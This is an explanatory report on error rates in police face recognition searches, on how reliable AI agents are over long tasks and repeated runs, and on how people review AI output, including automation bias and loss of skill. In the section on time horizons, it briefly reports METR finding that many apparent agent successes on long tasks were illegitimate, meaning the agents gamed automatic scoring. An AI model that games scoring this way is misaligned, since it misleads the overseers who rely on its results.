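Even with better software, a larger gallery is likely to contain a closer lookalike. Argueta and colleagues cite research by Pangelinan and colleagues in which adding people to a gallery raised the scores of wrong matches, while the scores of true matches stayed about the same. In another study they cite, by Vareto and colleagues, accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the gallery's size between 1,000 and 64,000 people, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

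### Lookalikes in photo lineups

In the United States, police often put the face that a search returned into a photo lineup, usually with five "fillers", people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, an arrest may follow. Argueta and colleagues tested whether the size of the database searched affects how often witnesses pick an innocent suspect.

The researchers recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, who viewed 622 lineups. All the photographs were police mugshots of African-American men. For each lineup, a student first studied a photograph of the "culprit" and sorted eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. After a break of about a minute, the student saw six faces one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Some lineups included him. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar other man that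 a face recognition program found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

| Student's choice | Culprit present | Lookalike from 500 images | Lookalike from 5,000 images | Lookalike from 24,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | – | – | – |
| The lookalike | – | 8% | 9% | 20% |
| A filler | 15% | 32% | 34% | 42% |
| Nobody | 30% | 60% | 57% | 38% |

When the culprit was absent, the right answer was to choose nobody. Students wrongly chose someone in just over 40% of lineups with a lookalike from either of the smaller galleries, and in 62.5% of those with a lookalike from the largest. They chose the lookalike, who was the innocent suspect, in 20% of the lineups drawn from the largest gallery, more than twice as often as in the others. If their wrong choices had been spread evenly over the six faces, that figure would have been about 10%.

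A witness's choice is therefore weaker evidence when the gallery is larger. Suppose a search is as likely to have found the culprit as a lookalike. If the witness then picks the suspect, the suspect is guilty 87% of the time with the smallest gallery (55 in 63) and 73% with the largest (55 in 75). The lineup is not independent of the search, because the software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit and the witness is responding to the same resemblance.

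Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence for this is weaker. On a scale from 1 to 10, students who picked someone gave an average confidence of 5.8 with the gallery of 500, 5.4 with 5,000 and 6.2 with 24,000. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. These averages include students who picked a filler, which would not lead to an arrest in a real case because the police know fillers are innocent. Students who picked someone when the culprit was present were more confident, with an average of 7.5.

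The main result is also limited because the lineups with the largest gallery involved only six culprits, and so only six lookalikes. Only students in the second phase of the experiment saw these lineups, and by then the researchers had replaced two of the original culprits, so part of the difference may come from the particular faces or students. More students also picked fillers with the largest gallery, although each culprit's fillers were the same in every lineup. That increase was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to suspect that something other than the lookalikes made these lineups harder.

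Real witnesses may do better or worse than the students, who had minutes to study clear photographs and no reason to be frightened. But real galleries are far larger. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, the search covered about 49 million photographs, some 2,000 times as many as in the experiment. It returned 243 candidates, and an examiner chose the one the software had ranked ninth. The lineup used an old driving licence photograph of Williams.

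Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a face search. Robert Dillon, one of the nine, sued police in Florida in 2026, alleging that a false face match led to his wrongful arrest. Another, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her, but she later lost her lawsuit against the Detroit police. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

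### The test of Britain's police database

In Britain, the best-documented problem concerns the threshold. Police have been able to search faces in the Police National Database for over a decade, and since 2021 they have used an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. They run about 25,000 searches a month. A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns and passes any likely match to an investigating officer, who is supposed to treat it as a lead and look for other evidence.

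The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the algorithm, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly extras and other actors, and some police cadets. They placed a photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. They then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in this database and 3,914 with it left out.

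With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. This result does not cover searches for people who are not in the database. The next table gives results for both kinds of search at five thresholds, with the false positive identification rate for each ethnic group.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
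| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more of every 100 people who are in the gallery, but produces a false match in nearly three of every 100 searches for people who are not. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more person in 100 and adds a false match in another 30 of every 100 searches for people who are not in the gallery. With photographs of this quality, there is little reason to set the threshold that low.

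At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the rate for white people is so low that it probably reflects a single false match, but the difference is far too large to be chance. The rate also differed between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%). At lower thresholds, the ratio between the rates for Black and white people shrinks, to about four at 0.70, but the gap in percentage points grows.

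A high threshold removes the false matches but not all the differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A false match puts someone in the gallery at risk, usually a person from the same group as the unknown person in the probe. The researchers therefore estimated who would be the top false match if the probes reflected the ethnicity and sex of the people police arrest. White men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the false matches, and Black women 1% and 9%. These estimates use the test gallery, which held equal numbers from each group. The real database probably contains far fewer photographs of Black women, and so fewer lookalikes for them.

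The real database is also about 106 times as large as the test gallery. If the formula held exactly, a false positive identification rate of 2.7% would rise to 1 − 0.973^106, or about 94%, and the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. The 94% figure is almost certainly too high, because most searches are probably for white men, for whom false matches were rare. But the rates in the table could still be much too low for a database of 19 million images.

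*Summary* states that, at the setting police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery, but it gives no false positive rate for that setting. The test results allow a rough estimate of that rate. The software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a false match. *Summary* describes the problem more mildly, as a greater likelihood of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

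### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs knew about the problem more than a year before the public did. They obtained internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced these differences. A month later it reversed the order, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

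According to the documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to about 3,500. The council's documents acknowledge that the change reduced bias but say it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

How much the police lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. If their photographs had been as clear as those in the test, the software would have returned 92% of the people who were in the database, even at a threshold of 0.90. Only 14% of searches returned anyone, so at most about 15% would have been for people in the database. At the lower threshold, 56 of every 100 searches returned a match, and about 41 of those 56 would have returned only innocent people.

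But real probes are often worse, and a blurred picture lowers the score of a true match too. The higher threshold may therefore have removed many correct matches, as the forces' complaints suggest. The council could have checked this by counting how many of the lost matches had been confirmed by operators and how many had led to the right suspect. The number of leads alone is a poor measure of a search system because it rises with every false match.

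The choice of threshold also depends on what happens after a match. A low threshold may be reasonable if an operator can dismiss most false matches in seconds and officers always require independent evidence, but it is dangerous if police can arrest someone on resemblance alone. Wilding and Boffey quote the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, as saying that humans are involved at every step and nobody takes further action until trained officers have carefully reviewed the results. *Summary* also says that police always seek other evidence before acting.

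The Home Office published the test in December 2025 but refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The association of elected commissioners who oversee police forces said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025). The police council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but this was weak reassurance because nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match.

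### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes after a face search matched him with security camera footage. Choudhury says he had never been to the city. He offered evidence that he was in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours.

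Choudhury, who has a beard, says the man in the footage looked about 18, had no facial hair and resembled him only in his curly hair. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they had known from the pictures that he wasn't the suspect. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. The second arrest added another photograph, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

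Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said that officers had based the arrest on their own visual assessment after the face search, and that racial profiling had played no part. In its reply to Choudhury's complaint, however, the force accepted that bias in the technology may have contributed. An officer added that there was no need to raise the case as a lesson for the organisation, because the use of face recognition was already under review.

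The visual assessment was a limited safeguard because the software had searched some 19 million photographs for faces like the one in the footage. The officers were likely to see some resemblance whether or not Choudhury was the burglar. Checking his whereabouts would have provided much better evidence, because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been in Milton Keynes that day.

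The case shows that the safeguards described in *Summary* can fail in practice, but one arrest does not establish how often such errors happen. It is also uncertain whether the algorithm's higher false positive rate for Asian people caused this error, because white people can have lookalikes in a database this large too. Wilding and Booth report that, in another case, South Wales Police had recently paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested after using face recognition and held for 13 hours.

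### The replacement algorithm and the inspection

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and about the same gallery as for the Cognitec algorithm. The new algorithm ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Across a wide range of thresholds, from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale, it returned every person who was in the gallery and made no false matches, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

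Outside it, differences between groups appeared again. At a threshold low enough to give an overall false positive identification rate of 5%, the rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those aged 42 or over. At a threshold high enough that the software missed 5% of the people in the gallery, it returned the right person in 97.4% of searches for Asian people and 92.5% for Black people. The new algorithm is clearly better than the old one, but police could still bring back some of the errors by choosing a different threshold.

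The perfect results also do not guarantee perfect searches of the full database. A system with a true false-match rate of nearly 0.1% could still make no false matches in 3,914 searches, and under the formula that rate would rise to several per cent with 106 times as many faces. The volunteers' photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed. The laboratory notes that scores can change with image quality, so police may need to adjust the threshold for the pictures they have.

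The replacement has taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to test the new algorithm early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it would go into operation that year. *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026), published in November, says that forces will be able to introduce it "from next year", meaning 2027. It describes the algorithm as highly accurate and "without bias", which is true of the laboratory's results within the best range of thresholds. The ministry also plans a new watchdog and a law specifically on police face recognition.

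The Home Office had also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Their findings covered 291,341 searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) from CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software. That is about a year's worth at 25,000 a month. According to the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, the inspectors warned that the people who decide whether a match justifies knocking on someone's door do not always seem to have clear instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* describes related weaknesses that the data protection regulator had found in its own audits. Forces complied with the rules less often when they searched stored photographs than when they used live cameras, and the regulator told them to check that their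 systems were accurate and keep clearer records.

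## Long tasks and repeated runs by AI agents

An AI agent that rarely errs on a single step can still fail most long tasks because each step is another chance to err, just as each face in a large database is another chance for a false match. Agents can handle far longer tasks than they could two years ago, but the tasks they complete reliably are much shorter than the longest ones they sometimes complete.

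### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get every one right, and it errs on each with probability e, whatever happened before. Then

chance of success = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
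| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets an AI agent complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

The formula underestimates how often agents succeed if they repair their mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine of every ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of success on a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports from a reading of transcripts that newer models adapt much better to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

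Assuming a constant error rate is too optimistic when one mistake leads to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Five of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

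To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns shown to the model. Even with a flawless record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict how a text continues will tend to continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not. One of these, OpenAI's GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, or about one error in 3,000 steps under the formula.

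Reasoning does not remove every effect of task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the chain continued. If the error rate had stayed constant, the model would have got about 76% of the 48-step chains right. Zhao's figures imply that it got at most 22% right. A second small model also did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore be too low for long ones, even if the steps are identical.

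### How the manageable length has grown

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score, and agents do worse on messier work.

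From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

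In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult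 for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is too low for most unsupervised work, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizon for 80% success was 25 minutes. The best public models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, according to a METR report quoted in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In the same report, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so automatic scoring alone would have overstated the agents' performance.

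### Why the simple formula misses the 80% horizon

Ord explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that if an agent's error rate is constant, its 50% horizon should be about three times as long as its 80% horizon. The measured ratio was four to six in METR's original study and about eight in early 2026. Ord has since concluded that agents' error rates probably fall as a task goes on.

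Zhao shows that the success curve cannot establish that an agent's error rate changes during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent errs on 0.2% of steps in half of its tasks and on 2% in the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 22 steps and to 50% at about 90, roughly four times as many, although the error rate within each task is constant. Real tasks also vary in difficulty. According to METR, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

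Repeated runs also test whether an agent's error rate stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one four times as long. The horizon for four successes in four runs should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This would fit an error rate that rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. But the inference also assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and in Zhao's own experiments they were not. It is therefore still unclear how agents' error rates change during a real task.

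### Success once and success every time

An agent's success rate on a single run leaves open what happens if people run it again. If it succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k runs = p^k

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a success rate of 70%. Over three runs, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (0.7³).

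Which figure matters depends on the consequences of a failed run. If a program can check the results, as Lean does with proofs, one success is enough and failed runs only use computing time. If each run sends a refund to a customer, every failure matters. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a model which is much more likely to succeed at least once in k runs than in a single run can already produce solutions that it does not produce consistently. Further training might make these solutions more frequent, but the gap between the two rates can't be used to predict by how much.

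*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. The last column is an estimate of how often 20 further runs would all succeed.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2 completed 44 of the tasks in every run and 77 in none. Its results varied between runs on the rest, about three-quarters of the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar gap for coding agents over fewer runs. Their scores were two to three times as high when one success in three runs was enough as when all three runs had to succeed.

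These results also show that p^k is a poor estimate of the chance of succeeding k times in a row when p is an average across tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs on the business tasks. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about 0.002% of the time, but the estimated rate is 46.9%. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it completes nearly every time. Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by success in all 20 runs, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

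### The Princeton study of 15 models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, examines whether agents have become more dependable as they have become more capable. The researchers tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks, such as changing a booking, and excluded 24 with known errors.

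Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set randomness to zero in models where it was adjustable. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, adding typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In separate tests, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules.

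The study defines outcome consistency as

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that fails everything is thus perfectly consistent. Because five runs are few, an agent with a 50% chance on every task would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

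Consistency was low for every model and hardly improved over the two years. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

Agents handled broken tools better than reworded requests. Most recovered from timeouts and error messages with little loss of accuracy. Rewording had little effect on most leading models on τ-bench, but it caused large drops in accuracy for several models on GAIA. A booking system like those in τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, while on the open web, which GAIA tasks use, a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different search.

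Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, though overconfidence remained severe on τ-bench. Even a well-calibrated agent may not help a user decide which results to check. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures. On GAIA they were not, and some of the most recent were worse.

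Rule violations were much rarer in recent models, and most were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

The study combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and the quality of confidence ratings into one reliability score. Over two years, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. The difference is real, but it is partly due to how the score is calculated. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs out of five is more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Most models were also close to the maximum score for handling faults and changed formats from the start, so those parts of the score had little room to rise.

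GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on the 507 business tasks was 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's, and its estimated rate of success in all 20 runs was 35 points higher. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that consistency can improve quickly in later models.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used only one agent design (the tools and instructions around the model) on each benchmark, and a different design might give different results. The AI judge of rule violations can be wrong. Setting randomness to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

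### Whether more capable agents will be reliable anyway

Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because, as Rabanser and colleagues argue in their appendix, greater capability alone guarantees reliability only in the limit of perfect accuracy. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state complete confidence and always be right. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, and developers can find the cause more easily if a model always fails on the same tasks.

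The objection is partly right even when accuracy is imperfect. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, or (2 × 0.9 − 1)², and at 99% the minimum is 0.96. Greater capability therefore forces consistency up on any fixed set of tasks, but not on the work people assign, because they give better agents longer and harder tasks. An agent with high accuracy on the original wording of a request may also still fail when a user phrases it differently.

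How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

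## Human checking of AI output

A person who reviews an AI system's output removes many of its errors, but misses some and may change correct answers. If reviewers' attention declines faster than the system's accuracy improves, more errors get through than before.

### How many errors survive a review

Let e be the system's error rate, m the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then

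errors that get through = e × m + (1 − e) × w

Take a reviewer who never overturns a correct output, so that w is zero:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that get through | 1% | 1.5% |

The newer system makes less than a third as many errors, but the reviewer misses five times as large a share of them. To keep the final error rate at 1%, the reviewer would still have to catch two-thirds of the errors. However, once the system's own error rate is below 1%, fewer errors remain than before, even without checking.

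Human review can raise the error rate if reviewers overturn too many correct outputs. If the reviewer of the newer system also wrongly overturns 2% of its correct outputs, that adds 1.9 percentage points and brings the final error rate to 3.4%, above the 3% without review. This becomes more likely as a system improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn.

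Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors partly because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. By the formula, they missed a tool in 1.6% of all pictures when a tenth contained one, and in 0.3% when one in 100 did. The miss rate nearly doubled, but tools became ten times rarer, so fewer got through. The rise in the table above is therefore possible but not inevitable.

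As an AI system improves, its remaining errors may be harder to spot, as with a wrong dose in a medical note or a police face search that returns a lookalike instead of the right person.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the system did not flag.

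*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below shows the formula's results for those 40.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate |
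|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of good screening software, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers.

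In more recent work with real language models, the model's help improved people's accuracy on average but still led them to give up some right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were wrong adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right, but physicians who were right gave up their answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

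Citations made the physicians more trusting but less selective:

| Model's advice | Physicians switched to right advice | Physicians switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Physicians were about four times as likely to accept good advice as bad when it came without a citation, but they accepted both at almost the same rate when it came with one. Questions on which the model could offer a citation may have differed in other ways, so the citation may not explain the whole change. Still, the result is a problem for developers who add sources to make answers easier to check, because many readers seem to trust an answer that has a source without checking it.

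Whether AI advice improves overall accuracy depends on how often it is right. In a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the feedback helps overall if it is right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, so their break-even point is about 42%. Most products are right much more often than that, which is why studies can show both serious automation bias and a net benefit.

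Experience somewhat protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* finds that made-up AI advice about ear infections misled medical students most and doctors with 11 or more years of practice least. Junior staff also gain most from correct advice, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, so withholding AI from them would remove that benefit as well as the risk of being misled.

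Some clinicians trust AI systems too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance in ten of them. But it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing a few mistakes, even though the system was performing as expected.

*Trusting the Tool* reviews research which found that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Explanations help when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise they can make over-reliance worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says over-reliance also seems to vary with the task, the interface design and whether people are held accountable for the result. The share of errors that people catch in one workplace may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

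### When people and machines together beat either alone

People and AI together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes and somebody can tell which to believe. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. People who know birds can probably judge when the AI is wrong, but people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for overruling it.

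Medical trials with language models have mostly followed the second pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The trial did not show that doctors using AI did better than the AI alone.

A 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues got a better result by combining diagnoses from doctors and language models instead of having doctors review the models' answers. They collected diagnoses separately from doctors and several models for more than 2,000 written medical cases, then merged the lists with a formula. The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, mainly because doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it. No doctor saw a model's answer, so automation bias could not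 arise. However, a hospital using this method would have to pay doctors to work through each case in full, and much of the appeal of AI is that it saves this work.

Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did better with software than without it, but the trial did not test the software alone. Doctors also find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they use AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that wrongly flagged tissue is a drawback, because doctors using AI also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

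### Loss of skill

People who get used to a machine's help may become worse at the task, and then worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. It covered only examinations done without AI. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and 22.4% in the three months after.

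The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The centres also performed nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have been less thorough. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations in that period, which was below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. If AI helps, this suggests that some other change lowered detection. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, although attention can slip faster. One earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when a detection program was running.

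A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
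|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a drop of up to about five percentage points after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors had more practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

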